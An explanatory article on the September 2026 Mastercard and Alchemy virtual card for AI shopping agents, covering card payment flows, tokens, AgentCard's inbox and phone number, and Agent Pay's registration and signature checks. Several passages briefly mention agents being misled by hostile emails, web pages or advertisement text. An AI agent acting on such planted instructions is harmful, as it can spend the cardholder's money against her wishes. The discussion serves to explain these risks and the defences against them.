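# The Mastercard and Alchemy payment option for AI agents

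## What Mastercard and Alchemy announced, and how card payments work

The Mastercard and Alchemy payment option lets people give an AI agent a virtual card to buy things for them online. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, and a virtual card is a card number with no physical card. Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, announced the option in a post on X on Thursday 17 September 2026. Mastercard was to roll it out that week, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026), a news report on the post.

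Fortune published a fuller description the next day. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that an agent with the card can buy from online shops without checking in before each purchase. The cardholder can cap the agent's spending or restrict it to certain retailers. The cardholder can also require approval before checkout, so that the agent finds the goods but the person decides whether to buy them.

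Sataua does not name Alchemy as Mastercard's partner and mentions the company only for its earlier work with Visa. The two reports probably concern the same product, since both describe a Mastercard payment option for AI agents that arrived in the same week. Sataua's article also links the option to Mastercard's page for Agent Pay, its general programme for card purchases by agents, so the new card is probably part of that programme.

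### The two companies and their earlier launches

Mastercard runs a card network that spans 3.7 billion accounts worldwide, according to Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* It passes messages between buyers' banks and sellers' banks and writes the rules those banks follow. It does not lend to shoppers, hold their accounts or issue cards to the public, so a bank or licensed card company has to issue any card that an agent uses.

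Alchemy's usual customers are software developers. Applications that use a blockchain (a shared ledger, explained below) need a connection to the computers that maintain it, which Alchemy provides as a service. The Block's *Alchemy unveils Visa-powered virtual payment card for AI agents* (2026) notes that some people call Alchemy the "AWS of web3", after Amazon's cloud computing business. The San Francisco company now also seeks customers among AI developers. It calls itself the largest "AI developer and infrastructure platform for the onchain economy" in a press release reprinted in SalesTechStar's *Alchemy Introduces AgentCard, a Payments and Identity Platform for AI Agents*. According to Alchemy's *Introducing AgentPay*, its platform handles more than $1 trillion in transactions a year for customers such as Robinhood, Stripe and Coinbase. That is the company's own figure for blockchain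 traffic in general, not a measure of how much agents spend. Alchemy is a different company from Alchemy Pay, which sells crypto payment services.

Both companies had been building products for agents before September 2026:

- **29 April 2025.** Mastercard launched Agent Pay. Mastercard (2025) said it would register and verify agents before they could pay, and that consumers would control what an agent may buy.
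- **Spring 2026.** Alchemy released AgentPay, a tool for merchants, in open beta. A seller registers its existing API, the interface through which other software uses its service, and AgentPay translates between the different payment systems that agents use. It does not hold or settle money.
- **10 June 2026.** Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for fast and often tiny payments between software agents. Mastercard (2026) listed Alchemy among more than 30 initial participants and supporters.
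- **18 June 2026.** Alchemy launched AgentCard on Visa's network. It gives an agent a payment credential, an email address, a phone number and a crypto wallet.
- **17 September 2026.** Alchemy announced the payment option with Mastercard.

Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, is easy to confuse with AgentPay, Alchemy's tool for merchants. Alchemy's AgentCard is also easy to confuse with Agentcard, an unrelated startup. The startup issues virtual Visa cards that close after one charge, according to API Evangelist's *Agentcard*.

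Alchemy was therefore already working with both card networks by mid-June. When AgentCard launched, its co-creator, Flor Ronsmans De Vry, told The Block that the next phase was to give developers access to every payment system an agent might need. Adding Mastercard to AgentCard would fit that plan, and it may be what Alchemy contributed in September. But that is a guess based on the sequence of events, and the Mastercard product may not have the same features as the Visa one.

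### An ordinary online purchase

Suppose a woman buys a $100 coat from an online shop with a Mastercard credit card. She is the cardholder. The bank that gave her the card is the issuer, and it approves or declines each payment. The shop is the merchant, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that accepts card payments for it. Mastercard is the network that connects the acquirer to the issuer.

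The first step is authorisation, which usually takes a second or two. She types her card number, its expiry date and the security code into the checkout page. The shop sends these details and the amount to its acquirer, the acquirer sends a request to Mastercard, and Mastercard routes the request to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, that she has $100 of credit left and that the purchase does not look like fraud. Sometimes it also asks her to confirm the payment in her banking app or with a code sent to her phone. It then sends its answer back along the same route. If it approves the purchase, it sets aside $100 of her credit, but no money moves yet.

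Clearing follows, typically when the shop ships the coat. The shop submits the final amount, the acquirer sends the record through Mastercard to the issuer, and the issuer posts the charge to her account. Mastercard works out how much the banks owe one another.

Settlement moves the money between the banks and usually takes a day or more. The issuer keeps a fee called interchange. If interchange on the $100 coat is $1.80, the issuer sends the acquirer $98.20. If the acquirer takes another 70 cents to cover its own charges and the network's, the shop receives $97.50. These figures are illustrative, and actual fees vary with the country, the type of card and the merchant's line of business.

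If the coat never arrives, or the woman does not recognise the charge, she can complain to her issuer. Where the network's rules allow it, the issuer can start a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The money comes back from the acquirer, which normally recovers it from the shop. The shop may contest the claim with evidence, such as a delivery record, and Mastercard can rule on the case if the two banks still disagree. The outcome can depend largely on what the cardholder agreed to, which is harder to establish when software placed the order.

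The issuer decides whether to authorise a payment based on a short message that identifies the merchant, the merchant's type of business and the amount. The message does not normally list the items being bought. When an agent makes a payment, the issuer can therefore enforce a $100 limit or a ban on travel agencies, but it has no comparable way to enforce an instruction to buy a waterproof coat in size 12.

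### Why a payment token is safer than a card number

A card number is hard to keep secret because the cardholder has to give it to every shop she buys from. A thief who copies it from one shop can try it at another. A payment token is a substitute number that works only under set conditions, for example from one phone or at one merchant.

The network can issue the token and record which card it stands for. When the woman pays, the shop receives the token and sends it to its acquirer as if it were a card number. Mastercard checks that the conditions are met, looks up the real card and passes the request to the issuer. Many tokenised payments also carry a code that is valid for a single transaction, so a copied message is of little use later. The shop never holds the real number, so if thieves break into its database, the bank can cancel the token without disabling the card or any other token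 made from it.

When Mastercard launched Agent Pay, it already used payment tokens for contactless payments by phone, cards that shops keep on file, and subscriptions. For agents, it added the agentic token, a payment token tied to a particular agent and to the user's permission.

The case for tokens is even stronger when the shopper is a program. If someone pastes a real card number into a conversation with an agent, the number may remain in the conversation history and in the logs of the company that runs the agent, and the agent could enter it on a fraudulent website. A token with a low limit keeps the loss small. Mastercard also has a commercial reason to favour tokens. It wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the cards that consumers have already chosen, which would preserve their payment preferences and rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments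 for Agentic Commerce* (2026). However, tokens don't prevent mistaken orders, because every check on a valid token will succeed even if the agent buys the wrong coat from a permitted shop.

### Agents, blockchains and stablecoins

Mercury, which offers a similar card on Mastercard's network, defines an AI agent in its help page *Agent cards* as software that "can complete tasks on its own, without a person doing each step". Most current agents consist of a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. The model receives a goal, then repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it judges the task complete. An ordinary chatbot can recommend a coat, but an agent can also open the shop's website, pick the size, fill in the address and, if it has a means of payment, place the order.

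A blockchain is a ledger stored as copies on many computers. The computers follow shared rules to agree on each new batch of entries, so no single bank or company has to maintain the ledger. People and programs control their holdings through a wallet, which is software that stores the secret keys needed to authorise a transfer.

A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain, designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The company that issues it typically holds cash or government debt as backing. A stablecoin payment moves directly from one wallet to another, often within seconds, without separate stages of authorisation, clearing and settlement. It also has no chargeback unless someone adds a comparable process.

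The published description of the September option includes no requirement that shoppers own or understand any of this. Sataua describes a card for use at online retailers, and a card payment can run entirely through the banks and the card network. The purchase itself may therefore not use a blockchain, even though a blockchain company is part of the deal.

### Why online checkout assumes a person

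Mastercard's *Signals* (2026), from the company's Foundry unit, observes that trust in payments has for decades rested on a simple act that others can verify, such as tapping a card, entering a PIN or clicking "buy". Online, that click ties a person to a particular item at a particular price. It comes at the end of a visit that the shop's fraud software can compare with normal human browsing. The issuing bank can also infer from the click that a customer is probably there to respond if it sends a code.

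An agent disrupts this process. Suppose the woman tells her agent on Monday to buy a waterproof coat for under $100 when one comes into stock, and the agent finds one at three o'clock on Thursday morning. She consented three days earlier, in general terms, and never saw the coat. The visit comes from a data centre, and the agent moves through the page in a way that no human would. Many shops block such visitors because criminals also use automated programs to test stolen cards and buy up scarce goods. If the issuer asks for a code, she is asleep and can't enter it.

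The agent could instead use her browser and saved card. The order might then go through, but the shop and the issuer would have good reason to believe that she had placed it herself. This is worse in some respects, because nobody could tell an agent's purchase from its user's, and the record would be misleading if she later disputed the charge.

Mastercard makes the agent recognisable to merchants and leaves the rest of the checkout largely as it is. According to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, merchants can verify an approved agent when it reaches their website, and the agent can then enter a token in the existing card fields. In place of the user's click, Mastercard offers Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user allowed. It developed this record with Google, and *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it in March.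 Mastercard presents both as parts of its agent payments work in general. How far the option with Alchemy relies on them is not public.

### Terms that remain undisclosed

Alchemy's post appears to be the only account of the option's terms that either company has published. There is no public list of the countries where the option works or the issuers that take part, and no public figure for how many people have used it. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, said in an October interview with Roberts (2026), *AI agents are shopping like never before*, that shopping by agents had reached "a bit of a turning point", but he was speaking of the market as a whole.

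The fees for cardholders, agent developers and merchants are also unknown. Some competitors publish theirs. According to a comparison by the crypto data company CoinGecko, the payments company Stripe charges 10 cents for each virtual card it issues for agents, plus a fee on transactions once they pass $500,000 in volume.

Even more basically, it is unclear what kind of card the option uses. "Virtual card" could mean a new card with its own account or balance, or a token that draws on a card the user already has. Mercury offers the first kind, an agent card that works like its other virtual cards. Agent Pay is built around the second kind, which also fits the preference Mastercard expressed in October for consumers' chosen cards. The link to Agent Pay in Sataua's article makes a token more likely for the September option but does not settle the question. The kind of card determines which bank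 approves the agent's purchases and handles the user's complaints, and whether the user keeps earning rewards from an existing card.

Alchemy also sells prepaid virtual Visa cards for agents, which come in amounts from $5 to $200 and work only at US merchants, according to ClawHub's *agentcard.ai*. There is no evidence that the Mastercard option has the same limits.

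## What Alchemy's AgentCard gives an AI agent

An AI agent often needs more than a card to buy something online. Most shops ask for an email address at checkout, and some won't take an order until the customer has opened an account and entered a code sent by email or text message. An agent with a card number but no inbox or phone can't complete that step.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *building the agentic economy* uses a weekend trip as its example. The flight, hotel, rental car and restaurant each require an account, a verified email address and payment details, so an agent that plans the trip perfectly may still fail to book any of it. Christian Bryant had the same problem with his sales outreach agents. According to his launch note in hunted.space's *Clawcard*, he had to watch over them during payments and look up verification codes for them, so he built Clawcard, a rival to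 AgentCard.

According to the press release in SalesTechStar, a developer requests AgentCard's payment credential, email address, phone number and crypto wallet through one API, and setup takes less than a minute. That time covers only the developer's work. If the agent will spend from a user's own card, the user presumably also has to link the card and consent to its use. The agent can run on a model from any provider, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

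### From sign-up to refund

Suppose the woman who wants a waterproof coat has an agent with AgentCard. The agent finds the coat at a shop that requires an account, and signs up with its own address at agentcard.email. The shop emails a code to that address. AgentMail, the startup that runs the inboxes, alerts the agent's software as soon as the message arrives, so the agent can enter the code before it expires. *How AgentCard by Alchemy gives every paying agent its own inbox*, Perera's post on AgentMail's blog, describes this process. If the shop texts the code, the agent uses its phone number instead, but this may not work everywhere. Some websites reject numbers from internet phone services, and the press release does not specify what kind of number AgentCard provides.

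The agent could use the woman's own inbox, but that would be riskier because anyone who can read her email can probably reset the passwords to many of her other accounts. With a separate inbox, the agent sees only the mail that its own shopping generates. But the shop's delivery notices then go to the agent, and the order sits in an account that she may never have opened herself. Strangers who learn the agent's address can also send it messages meant to mislead it.

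At checkout the agent enters its payment credential, and the shop emails an order confirmation. AgentCard can get an agent past many of a shop's checks, but the agent's phone number is little help if the issuing bank wants to verify the payment, because banks normally send the code to the number they have on file for the cardholder.

The receipt lists what the agent bought, which the issuer normally can't see. AgentMail's software extracts the items, prices and order number from the email. Perera says AgentCard can then compare them with the limits on the agent's spending. This could reveal that the agent ordered the wrong size, though only after it had paid.

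If the coat doesn't fit, the agent can email the shop from the same address and read the reply. A refund normally goes back to the card used for the purchase. If the shop refuses, the woman still has to raise the matter with her card issuer, and the emails in the agent's inbox may help her case.

The crypto wallet isn't used for these purchases unless the shop accepts crypto. It is for other sellers, mainly online services that charge software directly. Alchemy also has a more experimental product for developers called Agent Wallet. Blake Duncan, an Alchemy engineer, treats it as separate from AgentCard in This Week in Fintech's *Alchemy Is Building the Wallet Layer for Agentic Commerce You Can Trust*.

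Perera's article is marketing for AgentMail, so its claim that agents' transactions rose by about 70% after the integration deserves caution. Its description of how the inbox works is more credible because it names specific functions, and because Ben Yu, Alchemy's project lead for AgentCard, endorses the product in the article.

### How AgentCard chooses a way to pay

AgentCard includes software that selects a payment method for each purchase, which Alchemy calls a routing layer. By default, the agent makes a tokenised card payment through the shop's ordinary card fields.

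Some sellers also accept an agent payment protocol, a set of rules that lets a seller's software quote a price and an agent's software pay it without a checkout page. According to The Block, AgentCard will support x402, which began at Coinbase, and Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). For example, an agent that needs a weather forecast before it chooses a coat might pay a data service a few cents through x402. Alchemy's AgentPay helps merchants accept such payments.

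These protocols do not always involve crypto. Visa has published a specification for card payments over MPP and software that implements it. An agent could use this to pay a merchant with its user's card without going through a checkout page.

If a merchant supports no agent protocol, AgentCard falls back to a single-use card token. It is unclear how this fits with the default, which is also a card token. Perhaps the router checks for an agent protocol first and uses a card token when it finds none, as would happen at most shops today. Or AgentCard may keep a reusable token for some merchants and create single-use ones for others. The press release fits either reading. The coat is paid for by card in both cases.

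Alchemy says the router picks the "best available" method but does not define "best", which could mean cheapest, fastest or most likely to succeed. Alchemy also promises in its press release that AgentCard will upgrade the payment path automatically as more merchants adopt agent protocols. That saves developers work, but the user may care which method the agent uses, because a card payment comes with chargeback rights and a stablecoin payment usually does not. The press release mentions no setting that would keep every purchase on the card. A user could probably do this by leaving the wallet empty, since the agent would have no stablecoins to spend.

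### The June integration with Visa

In June, Alchemy connected AgentCard to Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's group of services for purchases by AI agents. Visa issues the payment token, and Alchemy delivers it to the agent. Developers can restrict the agent by merchant category, budget or transaction size.

CoinGecko's *Top Agent Cards for 2026* describes AgentCard as a layer on top of Visa's system, with the same rules on approval and credential reuse. In the early rollout of Visa's system, the consumer receives a notification and approves each purchase, although Visa expects to relax this requirement as trust grows.

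Alchemy promises purchases "without the consumer ever touching a checkout screen". An agent that needs the consumer to approve every order by tapping a notification would still fit that description, but it would be less independent than the phrase suggests. Alchemy's examples are an agent that books a vacation, orders groceries or renews a subscription, but CoinGecko found no outside reporting that agents do these things at scale with AgentCard.

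The press release describes the integration as available to consumers and businesses. But Visa was still deploying Intelligent Commerce in September, according to Sataua, so some cardholders may have had to wait.

### Other products with the same name

Several other companies use the name AgentCard or a close variant. Alchemy's product is at agentcard.ai, which PYMNTS links to in its report on the June launch, *Alchemy Teams With Visa on AI Agent Payment Stack* (2026). The startup Agentcard, which appears to be a separate business, is at agentcard.sh.

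The startup accelerator Y Combinator lists Karen Serfaty, the chief executive, and Felipe Abello as the founders of agentcard.sh, and doesn't mention Alchemy in its profile of the startup. Yu and Flor Ronsmans De Vry, the product's co-creator, speak for Alchemy's AgentCard. The startup's products also differ from Alchemy's, as the next part explains.

Capitalization does not distinguish Alchemy's AgentCard from the similarly named startup. WorkOS's *MCP Night 4 demo recap* (2026) uses "AgentCard" throughout but is about the startup. At that event, on 21 May, Serfaty had an agent create a card with a $1 limit, then buy an $8 OpenAI subscription with another card made for that exact amount. She approved each step, and each card stopped working after one use. The demonstration is evidence that one-time cards can work for agents, but not that Alchemy's product works the same way.

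Documentation from the startup Agentcard lists Mastercard, American Express and Discover among the cards the company can store for an agent. A reader who mistook this for Alchemy's documentation would wrongly conclude that Alchemy's AgentCard already supported Mastercard and that the September announcement added nothing.

There are at least three other uses of the name:

- Corpay, a business payments company, launched Agent Card in July 2026. It lets approved agents create virtual cards for a company's purchases, such as travel and advertising, as Bacudo (2026), in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*, reported.
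- Mercury launched its cards for agents in August under the name Agent Cards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026).
- In software documentation from Google Cloud, an AgentCard is a machine-readable description of an agent's skills and of how to connect to it. It has nothing to do with payment.

### An existing card or a new one

Accounts of AgentCard differ on what the agent receives. According to the press release in SalesTechStar, the agent pays with a Visa-issued token that preserves the user's rewards, credit line and card benefits, and the user doesn't need a new account. CoinGecko likewise describes AgentCard as a wrapper around whichever Visa card the user links. Duncan told This Week in Fintech that with AgentCard "your agent has access to your credit card". But Perera calls the product "one-time-use credit cards", which suggests a new card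 for each purchase.

These descriptions may be compatible, because a one-time card number can draw on an existing account. Stripe offers this through Link, its consumer digital wallet. Once a user gives an agent access to the wallet, the agent can request a one-time card for a particular purchase, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Perera could be describing something similar, perhaps the single-use tokens that AgentCard falls back on.

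That explanation does not account for the prepaid cards in ClawHub's listing for agentcard.ai. A prepaid card has its own balance, so it can't be just another number for the user's credit card. The most likely explanation is that Alchemy uses one name for two kinds of credential, a prepaid card and a token for an existing Visa card, and that the token was added with the June integration. The press release describes AgentCard as a product that "now integrates" Visa's services, which suggests that it had some other way to pay before. Alchemy has not published a clear account of how the two are related.

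The choice makes a practical difference to the user:

| | Token for an existing card | New prepaid card |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The agent draws on the card's credit line or bank balance | Someone pays money in first |
| Most the agent can spend | The token's limit, or the available funds if lower | The balance on the card |
| Rewards | The user earns the card's usual rewards | The user earns only what the new card offers, if anything |
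| Identity checks | The bank has already checked the user, who must show that the card is hers | The new issuer may need to check the user's identity |
| Complaints | The user's own bank | The new card's issuer |

The startup at agentcard.sh sells both kinds of service, which makes it a useful comparison, although its terms do not apply to Alchemy. Its Vault stores a user's existing cards in encrypted form. Unlike a payment token, the Vault holds the actual card details. The user needs no new identity check, earns her normal points and takes any chargeback to her bank. The startup's Issuing service creates a new card backed by a balance in the stablecoin USDC. The user has to pass an identity check and earns the startup's own points, and the startup handles chargebacks, according to its documentation.

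If the agent bought the $100 coat with a token, the charge would appear on the woman's usual statement. With a prepaid card, she would have to load at least $100 before the agent went shopping. That is less convenient, but it limits her loss to the balance even if the spend controls fail. Refunds can be more awkward with a one-time card, because if she returns the coat after the card has closed, the issuer needs some way to return the money to her.

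### What adding Mastercard would change

If the September option extends AgentCard, as seems likely, it mainly benefits people who prefer to use a Mastercard. The June integration covers Visa cards, so these people would have had to link a different card or use a prepaid one. With Mastercard support, they could keep the rewards and credit line they already have. The option would make less difference to where an agent can shop, since most online shops that accept one network's cards also accept the other's.

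A developer could serve both groups through Alchemy's API without building a separate connection to each network, but the two systems would still work differently. According to CoinGecko, Visa's early rollout requires the consumer to approve each purchase, while in Mastercard's Agent Pay the consumer usually gives consent and sets limits in advance. The agent might therefore buy the coat at three in the morning with a Mastercard, but have to wait for the woman to wake up and approve the purchase if her card is a Visa. Sataua describes the September option as letting the agent buy without checking in each time, which fits Mastercard's approach.

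Alchemy may have had another way to access Mastercard cards. In April 2026, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a platform that lets agents pay with cards from several networks, including Visa's competitors. The platform was then in a pilot, and Visa expected to make it generally available by June, according to Axios' *Visa unveils AI agent payment platform* (2026). There is no evidence that AgentCard uses it. A direct partnership with Mastercard could also give Alchemy's customers Mastercard's own agentic tokens.

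## How Mastercard ties a card to an AI agent

A bank that receives an ordinary card number can't tell whether a person or a program entered it. Agent Pay replaces the number with an agentic token, which Mastercard issues for a registered agent to use on one cardholder's behalf. When the agent pays, Mastercard can recognise the agent and the card, and the bank that issued the card can treat the payment differently from one the cardholder made herself.

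Mastercard's guides for developers and merchants describe much of the procedure. They cover Agent Pay in general, and neither company has confirmed which parts apply to the Alchemy option.

### Registering the agent

The company that runs an agent must register it before the agent can use Agent Pay. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, the agent must confirm the consumer's identity and get explicit authorisation before it buys anything. It must pay with tokens and never store raw card data. It must also record exactly what the consumer asked for, including quantities and constraints, and follow privacy rules. Mastercard lists agents that meet these requirements in a registry that merchants can check.

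The provider also creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the agent's messages to shops. It files the public key in Mastercard's directory so that shops can check those signatures. Mastercard assigns the provider a separate identifier, which it needs to request tokens.

The guide lists these requirements but not the tests an agent has to pass. An agent could handle card data perfectly and still misread the size a customer asked for, and a certificate is weak evidence of how the agent will behave after its provider switches to a new AI model. A stolen private key would be a more direct failure, because the thief could sign messages as the agent until Mastercard removed the key from its directory.

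Many agents are outside the scheme. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and it has no Mastercard credentials. It can still fill in a checkout form with a card number its owner supplies, but the purchase will look like any other online purchase to the bank.

### Linking the user's card

Next, the user gives her card number to the provider and agrees to have it converted into a token. The provider passes the number to Mastercard, so the provider's systems handle the real number at least once, although the agent should never see it. Banks can also enrol their own cardholders. Mastercard added this feature in February 2026, according to its *Release History*.

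Mastercard makes the provider responsible for checking that the user is the cardholder, since a thief could otherwise link a stolen card to his own agent. The leading providers use payment passkeys, which are secret keys stored on the user's phone or computer and unlocked with a face or fingerprint. In February 2026, Mastercard also introduced identity checks through the issuer's banking app for some of its checkout services, and began to notify issuers when a customer creates a payment passkey. These changes aren't specific to Agent Pay, so some of its providers may not use them.

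The guides don't describe what the issuer sees in this step or how it approves the request. When someone adds a card to a phone wallet, the network normally asks the issuer, which can accept, refuse or demand another identity check. Agentic tokens build on the same technology, so the issuer probably has the same options. If it accepts a thief's request, every later payment will carry a valid token, and the fraud will be harder to spot.

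Mastercard then creates the token, which may be limited to one use, one merchant or a set period, depending on what the user authorised. If the bank later suspends or replaces the card, Mastercard notifies the provider.

### How an agentic token differs from a phone wallet's

A phone wallet's token is tied to one phone. When the owner pays in a shop, she usually unlocks the phone, which is evidence that she is present. The phone then uses its own key to compute a one-time code for that payment, and the code is evidence that the phone was used.

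An agent usually runs in a data centre and can't tap a phone on a card reader. Its token is tied to the agent and to the user's permission, so the evidence of the user's consent may date from before the purchase. When the provider requests a one-time code, Mastercard itself generates the code, which it calls a Dynamic Token Validation Code. The agent then enters it in the field for the card's security code.

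The security code on a Mastercard has three digits, so it has only 1,000 possible values and is much easier to guess than the far longer code from a phone. Both codes work only once. The security code is optional in Mastercard's documentation, and without it the payment would depend more heavily on the token's other limits.

The token also marks the payment as an agent's. According to *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* (Fourez and Haymond, 2025), each transaction is tied to a specific, authorised Agent Pay interaction, so the cardholder can find out which agent acted for her. The public guides don't specify where this information sits in the message to the issuer, so it is unclear whether the issuer learns the agent's name or only that an agent made the payment.

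An agent in the scheme may not use a card that the shop already has on file, even after logging in to the user's account, because the bank would mistake the payment for an ordinary purchase and could not apply its rules for agents. Mastercard relies on agents to follow this restriction and asks nothing of merchants.

### From checkout to the bank's decision

Suppose the woman's agent has found the $100 coat and has her permission to buy it from a shop with an ordinary checkout form. Mastercard's *Making Payments* and a sample request from Mastercard show how the payment would work:

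1. The provider asks Mastercard for a one-time code. It sends the amount and currency, the shop's name and web address, and an identifier for the linked card.
2. Mastercard returns the token number, its expiry date and the code.
3. The agent enters these in the shop's card fields. It could fail here if it puts a value in the wrong field or can't close a pop-up.
4. The shop sends the details through its acquirer to Mastercard, as it would for any card.
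5. Mastercard checks the code and looks up the real card. The check will fail if someone has already used the code.
6. Mastercard sends the request to the issuer and indicates whether it validated the code. The issuer then approves or declines the payment on its usual grounds.
7. If the issuer approves and supports the service, Mastercard sends the transaction details to the provider.

The provider tells Mastercard the price in step 1, but *Making Payments* doesn't explain what happens if the shop then charges $120. A limit on the token might block the payment.

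It is also unclear whether the woman has to be present for the purchase. In *Making Payments*, the cardholder confirms the details before the shop submits them. According to Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, from about spring 2026, an agent can wait for a product to come back into stock, but the consumer currently has to return to complete the purchase. The agent would then have to wait for her, as in Visa's early rollout. The September option goes further by letting the agent buy without checking in. Mastercard may have relaxed its approach over the summer, or the playbook may describe what most agents did at the time rather than a network rule.

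The issuer may still want to check who is paying. For online payments, it often uses 3-D Secure, the system behind the codes and banking-app prompts that appear at checkout. An agent usually can't complete this step, so the check fails. Mastercard advises merchants to skip the standard check for registered agents, or to let the payment proceed even if the check fails and not treat the failure as a sign of fraud. A newer version of 3-D Secure suits agents better because the issuer can send a notification to the cardholder's phone while the agent waits, but the cardholder still has to respond.

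### What the merchant has to do

A shop can accept these payments without changing its payment software, because the token has the same format as a card number. Mastercard describes the work as minimal. The shop mainly needs to stop blocking agents. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to block automated visitors, stops registered agents as well as hostile bots. Form fields also need clear labels, and the price should be visible without complicated interactions.

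Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* suggests a separate checkout page for agents, without pop-ups, newsletter offers or advertisements. It also advises shops not to make agents open an account. If many shops followed this advice, agents would have less need for the email address and phone number that AgentCard provides.

Shops can also check that the card details arrived unchanged. The agent sends a signed hash, a short string computed from the token number, expiry date and security code. The shop computes its own hash from the details it received in the form. If a malicious script on the page has changed them, the two hashes won't match, and Mastercard tells the shop to decline the payment. The agent can also send a signed identity token, which lets the shop recognise a returning customer and credit her loyalty points.

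Payment companies can do some of the work for merchants. Fiserv, which processes card payments, planned to request network tokens on merchants' behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform*. This matters most for small shops, which are unlikely to have anyone who can build such checks.

### Telling a registered agent from a hostile bot

Agent Pay uses Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard under which an agent signs its requests for web pages. Shops have traditionally judged automated visitors by their internet address and the name their software reports. These are unreliable for agents because agents run on cloud computers with changing addresses, and anyone can fake the name.

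Each signature covers the shop's domain and the page requested. It also includes its creation and expiry times, a random value called a nonce that the agent uses only once, and a tag that identifies the scheme. The shop gets the agent's public key from Mastercard's directory and verifies the signature. To stop bots from simply copying a genuine request and sending it again, the shop should reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes and any nonce it has already seen in that time.

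Most shops would not check signatures themselves. Companies such as Cloudflare, which deliver web pages and filter traffic for many websites, can do it before a request reaches the shop. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe the seven checks that Cloudflare runs and announce plans for a rule that website owners could switch on to admit all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard.

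The instructions for shops that build their own check contain mistakes. The sample request in Mastercard's guide stays valid for an hour, although the guide sets a limit of eight minutes. Its sample code accepts Visa's two tags but omits Mastercard's, so a shop that copied it unchanged would reject every Agent Pay agent. Lohe and Allen also list only Visa's tags, although they describe the checks as covering both networks. These errors are easy to fix, but until they are, shops may wrongly reject some registered agents.

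A valid signature shows whose agent is visiting, but not whether the agent is doing what its user wants. A registered agent's signature stays valid even if a malicious web page has misled the agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent deals with what the user allowed.

Nor is an unsigned visitor necessarily hostile, since it may be an agent like OpenClaw with a real customer behind it. Mastercard recommends different treatment for five kinds of visitor:

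| Visitor | How the shop can identify it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registered with a card network | A signature that matches the network's directory | Full access and a simpler checkout |
| AI company's agent, such as ChatGPT's | The company's own signature or the software's reported name | Normal checkout, with payment authentication |
| Agent that a consumer runs herself | Usually only the name it reports | Free browsing and the standard checks at checkout |
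| Anonymous program | No identification | Free browsing, but stricter checks and limits on the number of requests |
| Hostile bot | Behaviour such as trying stolen passwords | Block and report it |

Shops can refuse even registered agents. The playbook cites *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which a US federal court ruled in March 2026 that a user's consent does not amount to authorisation from the platform. A user with an approved agent and a valid token could therefore still be unable to buy from a particular shop.

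Agents also need a way to recognise genuine shops. A criminal could copy a well-known retailer's website under a slightly different address, and an agent might miss details that would make a person suspicious. Mastercard wants merchants to register so they can prove their identity to agents, but according to its guide, this part of the system is voluntary and still in development.

### Checkout forms and direct interfaces

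An agent that fills in a checkout form has to interpret a page designed for people. It may use screenshots, the page's code or the labels that websites provide for screen readers, and many agents combine these. The great advantage of using the form is that it works at shops that have done nothing special for agents. But a new layout can confuse the agent, and it may mistake text in an advertisement for an instruction.

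With a direct interface, the agent's software exchanges structured data with the shop's software and never has to interpret a page. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* gives an example in which the agent sends the following with its payment token:

- a summary of the user's instructions
- the item, with its price, quantity and details such as size
- the merchant and the delivery address
- whether to buy now or later, and when the authorisation expires

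The shop compares the agent's record with the cart before it takes payment. If the record lists a size 12 and the cart contains a size 14, the shop can stop the order. An ordinary card payment doesn't include this check. However, the check can't catch the mistake if the agent misunderstood the user and recorded the wrong size.

Mastercard labels its example code "directional and conceptual only" and advises merchants to make their websites work for agents before building direct interfaces. Some direct checkouts already exist, such as those using Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a common set of rules for agents and shops that was live for eligible US merchants by spring 2026. If the Alchemy option follows AgentCard's default, most of its users will probably depend on forms for now.

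### What is confirmed for the Alchemy option

Public reports confirm little about how the September option works beyond the virtual card and its optional controls. They don't mention registration, passkeys, one-time codes or signed web requests. The main reason to assume that these apply is the link to Agent Pay in Sataua's article.

If the option uses Agent Pay, someone has to register the agents, because Mastercard allows only registered agents to transact, but it isn't obvious who would do it. Alchemy's customers are developers who build their own agents, and AgentCard's advertised one-minute setup would leave Mastercard little time to examine each of them. Alchemy might instead register as the provider and take responsibility for its customers' agents. Mastercard already works with intermediaries, and Mastercard (2025) named PayOS, Firmly.AI and Basis Theory among the "providers and enablers"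 preparing to go live.

This arrangement would be convenient for developers, but it might make the record less informative. The woman's bank might see that Alchemy's system bought the coat but not which developer's agent chose it. One careless developer could also damage the reputation of every agent that uses Alchemy's registration.

The virtual card could still be a new card with its own number, in which case much of this would not apply. The agent could then pay as any cardholder does, and the shop might have no sign that a program was buying. The issuer would know that the card was meant for an agent only because it had issued the card for that purpose.

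### Where Agent Pay is available

On 10 September 2025, Mastercard announced that Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders would be the first in the US to get access to Agent Pay, followed by all other US Mastercard holders by the holiday season. By 30 September, cardholders at both banks could use it, and Mastercard aimed to include all other US cardholders by mid-November, according to Fourez and Haymond. Cardholders elsewhere were to follow "shortly thereafter".

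Mastercard probably met the US target, at least mostly, but it does not appear to have published a confirmation. In its merchant guide from about spring 2026, Mastercard describes purchases by registered agents as "processing in production today". It also reports live transactions with Krungthai Card in Thailand and Santander in Latin America, and an expansion across Asia-Pacific.

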